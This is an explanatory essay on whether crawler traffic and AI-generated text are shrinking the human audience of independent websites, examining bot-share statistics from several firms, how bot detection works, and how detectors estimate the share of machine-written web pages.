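# Bots, generated text and the human audience of independent websites

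## How web pages find readers, and the argument that they are losing them

Independent publishing is publishing by individuals or small groups on sites they run themselves, whether or not they earn money from it. It includes personal blogs, hobbyists' repair guides, emailed essays that writers also post on their own sites, and small magazines run by a few friends. Most of these sites have no marketing budget and depend heavily on links from elsewhere, above all from search engines, to bring in new readers.

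Two changes have disrupted that arrangement. Programs now send a large part of the requests that web servers receive, and language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) write a large share of new pages. Many people conclude that individuals who write for human readers are losing their audience and will eventually give up. Judging that conclusion requires knowing how a page reaches a reader.

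### From a post to a reader

Suppose Ruth, who repairs old valve radios, publishes a post on her website about curing the hum in a 1950s set by replacing its capacitors. Her text and photographs are now on a server, a computer that stores the site and sends out copies. The server sends nothing until it receives a request, which is one message asking for a page or file. According to MDN's *How the web works*, the browser looks up the server's address and sends its request, the server replies with a status code (200 if all is well) and then the files, and the browser assembles them on the screen.

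Loading one page usually takes several requests. If Ruth's post consists of a page of text, a style sheet and eight photographs, loading it once takes ten. A page view counts each load once, however many files it includes. Neither count shows how many people read the post, because someone who returns to it three times adds three page views, and a program that fetches the text adds a request without anyone reading it.

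Ruth's friends may come because she told them about the post, but a stranger has to find it. The web has no central registry of pages, so Google discovers new ones by following links from pages it already knows or by reading a sitemap, a list of pages that the site's owner submits. Googlebot then fetches the post. A bot is any program, harmless or hostile, that makes requests without a person operating the browser. Googlebot is a crawler, a bot that collects pages in bulk for a search index, an archive or the training of AI models.

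After fetching a page, Google begins indexing. Its software analyses the text and images, groups the page with any others that have much the same content, and chooses one page to represent the group. The chosen page may then go into the index, the database that Google searches when somebody types a query. Google does not crawl all the pages it discovers or index all the pages it crawls, and a page in the index may still not appear for a given search. The company does not accept payment to crawl a site more often or rank it higher, and it does not guarantee any page a place in its results.

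Some months later, Anders, who is in another country, types a description of his radio's hum into Google. Google ranks the matching pages by hundreds of factors, which can include his location, language and device. If Ruth's post ranks high enough and he clicks on it, she gains a referral, meaning a human visit through a link on another site.

She may earn a fraction of a cent from an advertisement on the page. Anders may subscribe by email, which lets her reach him without a search engine, or he may write to tell her she has misread a component value. Most likely he mends the radio and she never hears of him. The personal blog post *On the web, humans are already outnumbered* (2026) describes an unspoken bargain in which the publisher gives the page away and a human visitor sees an advertisement or subscribes in return. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, points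 out that the tools of web advertising also depend on human visitors, because someone who sells advertising by the page view assumes that a person viewed the page.

### The machines that visit

Googlebot is one of many crawlers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs GPTBot to gather text that may be used to train its models, and OAI-SearchBot to find pages that ChatGPT's search feature can show. A separate program, ChatGPT-User, may fetch a page when a user asks a question. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides its bots in the same way. These purposes matter to Ruth because a crawler that feeds a search index may bring her referrals later, while one that gathers training text may never send her any. *AI Insights*, a public dashboard from Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, reports a crawl-to-refer ratio, the number of pages a platform's crawlers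 request for each visit the platform sends back.

An AI agent is a program, controlled by a language model, that visits web pages to carry out a task for a user, such as finding the cheapest supplier of a capacitor and adding six to a basket. Anthropic, for example, hosts browsers that Claude operates on a user's behalf. An agent can be hard to tell from a person unless it identifies itself. The programmer Simon Willison logged a visit from ChatGPT's agent and found that it signs its requests, which lets a site confirm where they came from.

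The oldest way for a site owner to give crawlers instructions is robots.txt, a small text file at the top level of the site, which Martijn Koster devised in 1994. The file names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it should not visit, so Ruth could ask GPTBot to stay away altogether and still welcome Googlebot. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the formal specification by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, states that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which are "not a form of access authorization". A crawler that ignores the file can still get the page. The file is also public, so an owner who lists a private folder in it reveals the folder's location. OpenAI warns that the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person starts its visits.

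Ruth's post can also reach a language model even if no AI company has visited her site. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has collected web pages since 2008 and gives its archive away. It publishes a new crawl about once a month and counted 2.16 billion pages in the one for October 2026. Filtered copies of the archive supplied more than 80% of the training text for GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, and many later models drew on it too. Researchers also use the archive to study what the web contains, but it is only a sample. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the organisation generally keeps a randomly selected subset of a site's pages, so the archive might include the post on hum but not the rest of Ruth's site. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt.

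### Who publishes independently, and what they want

One strict definition of an independent website comes from the IndieWeb, a community of people with personal sites. *The indieweb is for everyone* quotes its principles, which are to own your domain name, publish on your own site before posting anywhere else, and own your content. Many independent writers instead rent their pages from a newsletter company, but they too can publish without approval from an editor or employer.

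Independent writers want different things from their websites. Some want a living. The essayist Henrik Karlsson works full time on his blog, supported by subscribers and donors. He also thinks of a post as a very long search query that finds fascinating people, so he wants conversation as well as income. *Now's The Time To Start That Blog* mentions the occasional email from a reader as one result of writing. Credit matters too, and a writer who never hoped to earn money may still be angry to find the work on somebody else's site under another name. Some value the writing itself. Pew Research Center's *Bloggers* (2006) found that the main motives for keeping a blog were creative expression and recording one's own experiences, and that for most bloggers it was a hobby.

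These aims require audiences of very different sizes. A site funded by advertising needs thousands of page views, so a steep fall in referrals cuts its owner's income. A writer with a few hundred paying subscribers may hardly notice the same fall until some of them leave and new ones have no way to find the site. A diarist may need no readers at all. Seth Godin, a long-standing blogger on marketing, advises independent writers in *Blogs, traffic, and Google* to treat traffic as "a random gift" and to serve the smallest audience that can sustain them. This advice is sensible for writers who already have subscribers but less helpful to beginners, who still have to find their first ones.

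### The argument in four premises

Set out in order, the case for decline runs like this.

1. Most visits to web pages are automated.
2. Much new text on the web is generated, which is to say that a language model wrote it.
3. Human readers are therefore fewer for each human writer.
4. Writers who lose readers, or who see machines use their work, publish less.

So independent publishing shrinks.

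The usual support for premise 1 is a count of requests such as Cloudflare's, which Osmonbekov reports as 57.5% from bots in June 2026. The premise is about visits, so a count of requests does not quite match it. Premise 2 worries writers for a separate reason. Schumacher (2026), a blogger in the free-software world, asks whether expressing his thoughts is still worthwhile when a machine can produce similar-looking text much faster and in much larger quantities, and whether readers will still care. He decides that it is worthwhile. *On the web, humans are already outnumbered* makes most of the argument from premise 1 to the conclusion and ends by asking whom its author is writing for, but it also concedes that requests do not measure attention and that people are still well ahead of bots on attention.

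Premise 4 is a claim about people, and it combines two triggers that can act separately. *Is human writing still worth it in the age of AI?* (2026) describes a three-year break from blogging, caused partly by life events and a busy job and partly by doubt that the writing had any value once ChatGPT could produce an essay on any topic in seconds. Such doubt can arise without any fall in readership. John Dalesandro experienced both triggers at once, as views of his site dropped dramatically and he felt that his work had been stolen. He took the site down, which fits the premise. Six months later he put it back, which counts against the premise, because he had decided that sharing knowledge mattered more to him than the number of readers.

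### Dilution, crowding out and diversion

People who say that machines are displacing human writers may be describing any of three events, which Ruth's post can illustrate. Suppose the post receives 1,000 page requests in an ordinary month, 600 from people and 400 from bots, so the human share is 60%.

Dilution is a fall in the human share of traffic caused by more bots, with no loss of readers. Several AI companies' crawlers discover Ruth's site, and bot requests for the post climb from 400 to 1,400 a month. She still gets 600 human requests, but the total is now 2,000, so the human share has halved to 30%. Dilution can easily feel like losing readers. A small blogger who found that bots made about half the visits to his site titled his post *When Half My Blog Readers Turned Out to Be Bots*, which implies that the bots had once been readers.

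Crowding out is the loss of readers because generated pages take the places where readers would have found human-written pages. Somebody puts up forty generated pages on radio repair to collect advertising money, and several of them rank above Ruth's post. Anders searches and clicks as before, but he lands on one of the forty. Human requests for Ruth's post fall from 600 to 250.

Diversion is the loss of readers who get what they wanted from a chatbot or an AI summary instead of visiting the page. An AI summary is an answer that a model writes and a search engine shows above its links or in place of them. Google's AI Overviews are the main example. Ruth's post may still be the first link, and the summary may draw on it, but Anders reads the capacitor values in the summary and doesn't visit her page. Human requests again fall from 600 to 250, this time without anyone publishing a rival page.

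If bot requests stay at 400, crowding out and diversion both leave Ruth with a human share of 38%, and her server's log looks the same. To tell them apart, she would need to know where her link appeared in the search results and what appeared above it. The remedies also differ. If a search engine ranked generated pages lower, Ruth would regain the readers she had lost to them, but not those who never needed to click.

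### The missing step

With these three apart, the weak joint in the argument is easy to find. Write *V* for the number of page views that people make in a year, *g* for the share of those views that go to generated pages, and *N* for the number of human writers. The average human writer then receives

*r* = *V*(1 − *g*) / *N*

page views from people. Premise 3 is the claim that *r* has fallen. Bot requests, the subject of premise 1, do not appear in the formula at all, so they could rise tenfold and leave *r* where it was. Premise 2 looks closer to the mark, but it concerns the share of new pages that models write, whereas *g* is the share of people's reading that goes to such pages. A million generated pages that nobody opens leave *g* at zero.

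Premise 3 therefore does not follow from premises 1 and 2 alone. It needs a further claim, either that generated pages are drawing readers away from human-written ones (*g* is rising) or that people are opening fewer pages because they get answers some other way (*V* is falling). Both claims are plausible, but each needs its own evidence. *r* is also only an average, so it could hold steady while large sites gained readers and Ruth lost hers.

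Some automated requests do replace human visits, because people send programs to read pages for them. If Anders puts his question to a chatbot that fetches Ruth's post, her log may record a bot's request instead of a visit from him. But it is unknown how many such requests correspond to one lost visit. Sandi Besen, an engineer quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?*, says a research agent may run some 20 searches for a single question. Those 20 might replace one visit that Anders would have made himself, or none if he would not have looked. Her colleague Rynne Whitnah adds that, in a manner of speaking, bots have outnumbered people online for a long time, through scraping and search indexing. If she is right, many personal sites found their readers when most web traffic was already automated.

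## Automated traffic: what the share of bots measures

On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, posted that bots had passed human traffic online "for the first time in the Internet's history", and attributed the change to AI agents. In Cloudflare's data, bots made 57.5% of requests and people made 42.5%. Leong (2026), in *AI Bots Are Now Dominating Internet Traffic Over Humans*, took this to mean that agents had become the internet's primary users. The premise that most visits to web pages are automated rests largely on this figure and a few like it. These figures range from about a quarter to well over half for roughly the same period.

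### What each firm counts

Each firm that measures bot traffic counts only the traffic that reaches its own customers. Most of these firms sell protection against bots, so they have a commercial reason to make bots sound numerous. Their figures are still usable if the reader knows what each is a percentage of.

More than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. The 57.5% is a share of requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text and structure. It leaves out images, style sheets, scripts and the data that apps fetch in the background. Cloudflare also publishes a share of all requests, and people make far more of those than bots do. TechnologyChecker, a company that tracks websites' software, compiled Cloudflare's data in *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). It puts bots at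 34.8% of all requests in June 2026, the same month as the 57.5% figure, and 35.5% for July to September.

Ruth's post on radio hum shows how both can be true. Anders's browser fetches all ten of its files, while a crawler that needs only the text may fetch just the HTML. Each visit adds one request to the HTML count, but Anders's adds ten to the count of all requests. In June, bots made about 1.35 HTML requests for every human one, but only 0.53 requests of all kinds for every human one. People therefore made roughly two and a half times as many requests per HTML page as bots did. Some of that difference comes from phone apps, which can send requests all day without loading an HTML page.

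Mixing the two series makes the growth in bot traffic look alarming. FlowingData, a site about data visualisation, quoted Prince's post, recalled that bots had made up 30% of web traffic nine months earlier, and wondered whether the share would reach 90% next year. The 30% matches the bot share of *all* requests in September 2025, which was 29.4% in TechnologyChecker's data. By June, that share had risen to about 35%, not 57%.

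Imperva, a security company owned by the French group Thales, publishes the other widely quoted estimate that bots generate most traffic. Its *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts automated traffic at just over 53% of the total in 2025, up from 51% in 2024. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* divides this into hostile bots, at 40% of all traffic, and benign bots, at 13%. TechnologyChecker attributes the high figure to Imperva's customers, who want protection for pages that attract attackers, such as logins and checkouts.

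That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because DataDome also sells bot protection and finds half the share of bots. *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome analysed trillions of requests to more than 75,000 customer sites between July 2025 and June 2026 and attributed about 26.5% of them to bots and AI agents. The two firms may have different kinds of customers or distinguish bots from people differently, but their published summaries do not show which.

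Other firms have published narrower measurements. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) draws on more than a quadrillion interactions with the company's customers' sites and gives growth rates: automated traffic rose 23.51% in 2025 and human traffic 3.10%. Akamai's *AI Bots Threaten the Foundation of Web-Based Business Models* (2025) reported that AI bot activity rose by 300% in a year, but AI bots made up only about 1% of the bot traffic on Akamai's platform. Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, describes an analysis by 51Degrees of more than 3 billion visits in the year to May 2026. AI companies' bots accounted for 13% of sessions, up from 8% a year before. The count omits Googlebot because nobody outside Google can tell whether a given visit serves its search index or its AI features.

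| Firm | What it sells | What it counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Content delivery, security, tools to block or charge crawlers | Requests for HTML | Early June 2026 | 57.5% from bots |
| Cloudflare | As above | All requests | July to September 2026 | 35.5% from bots |
| Imperva | Application security and bot protection | Traffic to the sites and applications it protects | 2025 | 53% from bots |
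| DataDome | Bot protection | Requests to customers' sites | July 2025 to June 2026 | 26.5% from bots and agents |
| HUMAN Security | Protection against fraud and bots | Interactions with customers' sites | 2025 | Bots up 23.5%, people up 3.1% |
| Akamai | Content delivery, cloud computing, security | Bot traffic on its platform | 2025 | About 1% of it from AI bots |
| 51Degrees | Data on devices and web traffic | Visits | Year to May 2026 | 13% from AI bots |

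Reports from two firms show how much the mix of bots depends on whose sites are measured. OpenAI's bots generated about 69% of the AI-driven traffic that HUMAN Security observed in 2025. In the 51Degrees data they made up 0.09% of sessions, less than a hundredth of the AI bots' total, and Amazon's crawler led with 4.1%. The two periods overlap by several months, so changes in the web over time are unlikely to explain the difference. HUMAN Security also found that more than 95% of AI-driven traffic on its customers' sites went to retail, streaming and media, or travel companies. A radio repairer's website resembles none of these, and neither firm's data is a safe guide to which bots visit hers.

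### How software tells a bot from a person

A server has to infer who sent each request. The easiest clue is the user-agent string, a line of text in which the sender names its software, such as GPTBot or a web browser. However, the sender can enter any name. HUMAN Security checked requests labeled as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity, and found that a significant portion came from outside those companies' systems. Impostors use these names because many sites let well-known crawlers through.

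Network addresses are harder to fake. A site can check whether a supposed Googlebot request comes from an address that belongs to Google, and it can treat requests from rented servers with suspicion, since few people browse from a data centre. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) traced a quarter of global bot traffic to the cloud services of Amazon and Google. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports an analysis that found 27% of US bot traffic came from Virginia, which has many data centres. But someone using a VPN, which relays traffic to hide its origin, can also appear to be in a data centre.

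Detectors also study behaviour. Imperva's *2014 Bot Traffic Report* (2014) describes a system that cross-checks the technical fingerprint of each request, the origin of its address and the pattern of the visit. A visitor who opens 300 pages in a minute, in alphabetical order, is probably a bot. Some detectors run a small script in the visitor's browser to look for signs of automation. Pogorelec notes that attackers can suppress or imitate those signs, and that a program which requests data directly may never run the script.

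Some bots pass as people. Help Net Security reports that bots most often impersonate Google Chrome, and that firms can see only the AI programs that declare themselves or are caught by a detector. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) describes developers switching from declared crawlers to headless browsers, which are real browsers controlled by a program and often run by third parties. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of sending 3 to 6 million disguised requests a day on top of 20 to 25 million declared ones. A count that misses such requests overstates the human share of traffic.

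Detectors also make the opposite error and flag people as bots. Osmonbekov cites research at the University of Bamberg which found that detectors misfiring on real traffic produced soft-block rates of 7% to 15%. (A soft block typically puts an obstacle such as a puzzle in the visitor's way instead of refusing entry.) The systems behind the published bot shares may have different error rates, but when traffic is split almost evenly, errors of this size can change whether bots appear to be the majority. Suppose a site gets 1,000 requests from people and 1,000 from bots. A detector that wrongly flags a tenth of the human requests will report 55% bots, and one that misses a tenth of the bot requests will report 45%.

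A firm can also change how it classifies traffic without announcing it. Cloudflare's figure for the bot share of all requests jumped by about two percentage points on 24 September 2026 and stayed up. It jumped on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classifies as automated. That is the more likely explanation, since bot traffic had no obvious reason to rise in three distant countries at once.

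### Why a request is not a visitor

Even a perfect detector would count requests, not readers. In PPC Land's example, a person researching a camera might open three or four pages, while an agent with the same task can issue thousands of requests because each one costs almost nothing. Crawlers also fetch the same pages repeatedly. The same article reports Cloudflare's finding that more than half of the fetches by well-behaved bots were of pages that had not changed since the previous fetch.

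Much of the time people spend online barely registers in an HTML count. As Leong points out, people spend hours on streaming video, mobile apps and social media feeds without generating the rapid page loads that an agent does. Rynne Whitnah, the engineer quoted by IBM, gives Google's AMP system as a technical reason for a low human count. AMP keeps copies of some web pages and serves them itself, so a person can read a page without sending a request to the site that published it.

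Suppose Anders spends an evening reading three blog posts, scrolling through a photo app for forty minutes and watching a film in his browser. This loads perhaps five HTML pages. He then asks an agent to find the cheapest capacitors, and it opens sixty more. Measured by HTML requests, 92% of his evening's traffic is automated, although he is the only person involved and every request was made for him.

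The unit also matters when comparing firms. 51Degrees counts sessions, which group the requests from one visit, while Cloudflare counts individual requests. A crawler that fetches 500 pages in one run adds 500 to Cloudflare's count but might add only one to a count of sessions.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Let *h* be the number of times people load a site's pages and *b* the number of times bots do. The bot share is

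*s* = *b* / (*h* + *b*).

With 1,000 human loads and 430 bot loads, *s* is 30%. If bot loads then roughly triple to 1,350 while human loads stay at 1,000, *s* rises to 57%, even though no readers have left.

The share also rises from 30% to 57% if bot loads stay at 430 and human loads fall from 1,000 to about 320. Since *s* depends only on the ratio of *b* to *h*, a site's owner has to look at *h* as well to tell whether the site has gained bots or lost two thirds of its readers.

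The large networks publish figures for the growth of human traffic, and these point to dilution. The lowest is HUMAN Security's 3.10% for 2025. DataDome's is 13.2% for the year to June 2026. Belson reports that traffic on Cloudflare's network, excluding bots, peaked in late 2025 at 19% above its mid-January level, although some of that increase is seasonal, because traffic tends to rise in the second half of the year. If a site began with equal numbers of human and bot requests, and each grew at the rate HUMAN Security reports, bots would make 54.5% of its requests at the end of the year, and human requests would have risen by 3%.

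These figures are totals for each firm's customers, which include large shops and streaming services, not counts of people reading web pages. A busier shopping app could raise the total while blogs lost readers, so the totals cannot show whether particular writers have lost theirs. Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic to some of the most heavily crawled categories of site fell by as much as 40% in less than a year. Their article promotes Cloudflare's tools for controlling crawlers, and "as much as" gives only the worst case, but such a fall is consistent with growth overall.

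One blogger reports that human hits fell from about 3,000 a day to 500 while total hits rose. If the count is right, the site lost five sixths of its human hits while bot hits rose by more than 2,500 a day. This is one person's count, and some of the fall could have come from a filter that got better at spotting disguised bots and stopped counting them as human. Still, the blogger was right to look at the number of human hits, because a drop from 3,000 to 500 would be alarming whatever happened to bot traffic.

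A high bot share is normal for a small site and doesn't by itself mean that anything is wrong. Imperva divided its 2014 sample by number of daily human visitors and found that bots made about 50% of visits to the larger sites but 60% to 80% of visits to smaller ones. The blogger who was dismayed to find that bots made half his visits had a lower bot share than the typical small site in that sample. The likely reason for the difference between large and small sites is that crawlers visit on a schedule that depends little on a site's popularity. If bots visit Ruth's site 60 times a day, her bot share is 75% when she has 20 human visits and 3% when she has 2,000.

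If bot traffic grows enough, the human share becomes almost meaningless. TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026) reports a forecast by Thomas Seifert, Cloudflare's finance chief, that bots could generate 1,000 times as much traffic as people. The human share would then be about 0.1%. Ruth could still get 600 human requests a month, but her main problem would be the cost of serving 600,000 bot requests.

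### Whether bots passed people for the first time

Older reports contradict Prince's claim of a first in the internet's history. Imperva's bot-protection service, then called Incapsula, found in 2012 that bots made 51% of visits to its customers' websites. Imperva's *Bot traffic is up to 61.5% of all website traffic* (2013) drew its higher figure from 1.45 billion visits to 20,000 sites over 90 days. The share fell to 56% in 2014, in a sample of more than 15 billion visits. These figures cover only the firm's own customers and count visits, so they do not prove that bots outnumbered people across the whole web. They do show that a bot majority was an ordinary finding nearly ten years before ChatGPT.

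Imperva's estimate of the bot share of traffic was lower for 2025 (53%) than for 2013 (61.5%). The comparison is loose because its methods and customers have surely changed since then, but the figures do not suggest a steady rise.

The bot share moved in those years for mundane reasons. In 2013 Imperva attributed the rise to search crawlers that returned more often and to new services for improving a site's search ranking, some of which crawled a site 30 to 50 times a day. The bot share fell in 2014 mainly because of a decline in bots that fetch RSS feeds, the files that let people follow a blog from a reading app. Imperva took this as a sign that RSS was slowly dying. If so, the human share of traffic rose partly because fewer people were following blogs by feed, which did not help bloggers.

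Cloudflare's own records also cast doubt on Prince's claim that the bot majority in June 2026 was a first. According to Belson, people made about 43% of HTML requests on its network at the start of 2025, bots that Cloudflare did not class as AI made 50%, and AI bots and Googlebot made most of the rest. Bots of all kinds therefore made about 57%, almost exactly the share that Prince announced seventeen months later. In the first days of June 2025 the non-AI bots led people by as much as 25 percentage points, so the human share must have fallen to 37.5% or less. It had recovered to 47% by 2 December. Unless Cloudflare changed its classification between the two publications, bots in June 2026 had only returned to a position they held the year before.

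### Whether AI agents drove the rise

Prince attributed the crossing to agents. The statistic usually cited with this claim comes from HUMAN Security, which reported that traffic from AI agents and from browsers with built-in agents grew by 7,851% in 2025, or about 80-fold. HUMAN Security cautions that the 2024 volumes were very low, and even after this growth, agents made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025.

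By a rough calculation from the same report's figures, training crawlers supplied about 65% of the growth in AI-driven traffic between January and December 2025, AI scrapers 32% and agents under 3%. "AI scrapers" is the firm's term for bots that fetch current information for chatbots and AI search. If January's traffic is set at 100 units, training crawlers made about 90 and scrapers the other 10. By December the total had grown 187%, to 287 units, of which training crawlers made about 212, scrapers 69 and agents 5.

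Scrapers could arguably be counted with agents, since both visit pages on a person's behalf. On that broad definition, fetching for users supplied about a third of the growth in AI-driven traffic, half as much as training crawlers supplied. The calculation stops at the end of 2025, and agent traffic may have grown much faster in the months before Prince's post. However, PPC Land reports that HUMAN Security recorded a 4.3% fall in agent traffic in May 2026.

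Training plays an even larger role in Cloudflare's figures on the purpose of AI crawling. Weiss and colleagues put it at 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. For July to September, TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports 47.6% for training, 38.9% for mixed purposes, 8.3% for search and 3.7% for fetches triggered by a user's request. The mixed category probably consists mostly of Googlebot and Microsoft's Bingbot, which crawl for both search and AI training and together made 31.7% of AI crawler requests.

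These percentages are shares of AI crawler traffic, not of all traffic, and the two are easy to confuse. PPC Land wrote that bots made 57.4% of HTML requests in early June, and that training crawlers made up 50.6% "of the total" and search crawlers 10.7%. The two crawler figures add up to 61.3%, which is more than the share for all bots, so they cannot be percentages of the same traffic as the 57.4%. They fit Cloudflare's breakdown of AI crawling, in which training was about half.

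The labels are also unstable. TechnologyChecker retrieved Cloudflare's training share for the four weeks ending on 22 June 2026 three times and got 52.3% at first, 45.9% in August and 51.2% in October. The crawling had already happened, so only Cloudflare's classification of it can have changed. These changes are far too small to reverse training's lead over user-triggered fetches, but they make the speed of training's growth less certain. Weiss and colleagues give the share for spring 2025 as 22%, but under the October labels it is 32.6% for April to June.

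Agents could have caused the rise without appearing under their own label, but only if detectors recognised them as automated. A detector that mistakes an agent for a person adds it to the human count, which lowers the bot share. If the detector recognises the agent as automated but cannot identify it, the agent would fall among the non-AI bots. On 2 December 2025, bots made 53% of HTML requests on Cloudflare's network, and bots without an AI label accounted for 44 of those 53 percentage points. They include search-ranking tools and hostile scrapers, and may well include some of the headless browsers that TollBit describes.

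Between that day and early June, the bot share rose 4.5 points, from 53% to 57.5%. Declared fetches for users made up about 2.6% of AI crawler requests in June. Even if AI crawlers had made every bot request, those fetches would account for only 1.5 points of total traffic. If agents did push bot traffic above human traffic, most of them must have been unlabelled, and Cloudflare's published figures do not separate unlabelled agents from ordinary scrapers.

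## Generated text: how much of the web machines have written

The second premise of the case for decline is that a language model wrote much of the new text on the web. Three large counts published in 2026 give headline figures of about 24%, 10% and 50%. All three teams took their pages from Common Crawl's archive, and two used the same detection software. The 50% figure is a share of newly published articles, while the other two figures describe pages online in the summer of 2026. Even so, those two differ about threefold for English pages.

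### How detectors work

An ordinary web page has no reliable record of who wrote its text. Researchers therefore use detectors, programs that estimate from the text alone whether a language model wrote it.

Some detectors are classifiers, which learn from examples. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) compared texts that people had written with versions that a language model had edited, and used the difference to score the amount of editing. A model was then trained to predict that score from the edited version alone. Pangram, which sells detectors built this way, explains that a teacher who wants to know how much AI a student used has only the essay, not the earlier drafts. It also hired three experts to judge which of two texts contained more AI editing, and they generally agreed with its scores. Open Pangram, the free version, gives each text a number from 0 (entirely human) to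 1 (entirely generated). Researchers choose a threshold and flag any page that scores above it.

A classifier can learn AI's habits of wording. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), "notably" appeared 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "additionally" six times as often. But a classifier needs examples from the models it targets, as Hugging Face's *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Binoculars* points out. Producing them is expensive, and new models keep appearing.

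Other detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and tends to choose likely ones, so another language model can usually predict its prose better than human prose. The standard measure is perplexity, which is low when the model assigned high probabilities to most of the words. Perplexity alone can mislead, since a generated article about valve radios may have high perplexity because the subject is rare.

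*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), by Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, deals with this by using two models. One model measures how surprising the text is, and how surprising the other model's predictions are at each point. The second score shows how much surprise to expect from a machine writing on that subject. The detector, called Binoculars, divides the first score by the second. If the predictions score 3.0, a post that scores 2.4 has a ratio of 0.8 and looks generated, while one that scores 3.6 has a ratio of 1.2 and looks human. Binoculars needs no training on generated examples.

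Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* and chose Open Pangram and Binoculars. On a benchmark of fully generated English text, Open Pangram caught 72% and Binoculars 73%. On essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a model, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%. The two detectors will therefore give very different counts of AI-edited pages.

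### From flagged pages to a true share

A false positive is a human-written page that the detector flags, and a false negative is a generated page that it misses. Sensitivity is the share of generated pages that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of human-written pages that it does not flag.

Suppose a model wrote 100 of 1,000 pages, and a detector has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. The detector would flag 70 of the generated pages and 45 of the 900 human pages (5%). The flagged share would be 11.5%, although the true share is 10%.

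If *p* is the true share, the flagged share is *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity). Solving for *p* gives the standard correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.115 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.065 / 0.65, which recovers the 10%.

The raw figure is too high when generated text is rare and too low when it is common. If a model had written only 20 of the 1,000 pages, the same detector would have flagged 63, more than three times the true number. If a model had written 400, the detector would have flagged 310. An uncorrected series from this detector would therefore overstate generated text in the early years and understate it later, showing only about two thirds of the real growth.

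The correction works for a large collection of pages, but it cannot show whether a person wrote a particular page. People wrote 45 of the 115 pages flagged in the first example, and the scores don't show which ones. This matters to writers whose work a detector flags. Visokay and colleagues report that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies using AI.

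The correction also needs the right error rates. Specificity is the easier one to measure, because almost nobody published generated text before 2022, so any flag on an older page is probably an error. Visokay and colleagues tested Open Pangram on 30 crawls from 2019 to 2021. They had set its threshold to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in these crawls and 28.5% of the pages that combined English with another language. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. The team also ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

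Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a large set of web pages known to be generated, so researchers have to use benchmarks instead. Open Pangram detected 66% to 100% of the generated English text, depending on which benchmark Visokay and colleagues used. In other languages it detected only 36%, and the test texts came from models of about 2023.

### A quarter of pages, unevenly spread

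Visokay and colleagues drew 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots dated from January 2019 to August 2026. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words) after software had removed menus and other boilerplate. They sampled 20,000 domains from each snapshot, oversampling heavily linked ones, and later reweighted the results to match all eligible pages. Their statistical model uses the same logic as the correction above, but estimates the detectors' error rates and the true share together. It also lets specificity vary with a page's language, length, type of domain and position in the web's network of links.

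They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of eligible pages contained text that a model had generated or edited. The share was 32.8% for pages in English only and 17.0% for pages with no English. The second figure is less certain, since it depends on Open Pangram alone and ranged from 13% to 18% as the team varied its assumptions. Among .com pages the share was 29.5%, against 14.6% for .org, 6.1% for .edu and 5.8% for .gov. Differences in language, length and links explain only a little of the variation between domains. When the team gave every type of domain the same mix of pages, .com fell to 26.4% and .gov rose to 7.5%.

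Small publishers have the most reason to notice how the results vary by PageRank, which scores a site by the number and importance of the sites that link to it. The top PageRank tier holds about 900 domains, including those of WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, and 11.6% of its pages contained generated or edited text. In the bottom tier, which holds nine tenths of all domains, the share was 27.5%. The two lowest tiers account for 79% of the growth since December 2021. They include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor.

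Ruth's radio site would almost certainly be in the bottom tier. The study does not separate personal sites from small businesses, so we can't conclude from it that people like her have chatbots do their writing. It counts a roofer's generated page about gutter repairs the same as a hobbyist's generated blog. The bottom tier presumably also contains many pages that somebody generated to collect advertising money and that nobody links to. Even with these included, nearly three quarters of the tier's pages showed no sign of a model's involvement.

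Because of the same pattern, generated text makes up a smaller share of what a random surfer would encounter than of what exists. I calculate from the paper's figures that roughly 16% to 21% of the surfer's page visits would land on generated or edited text, compared with 24% of pages. (The range comes from letting the three tiers between the upper-middle and the lowest take any value between the values for those two tiers.) Real readers follow search results, subscriptions and friends' recommendations, so this estimate does not measure *g*, the share of people's page views that go to generated pages, but it does suggest that a count of pages overstates *g*.

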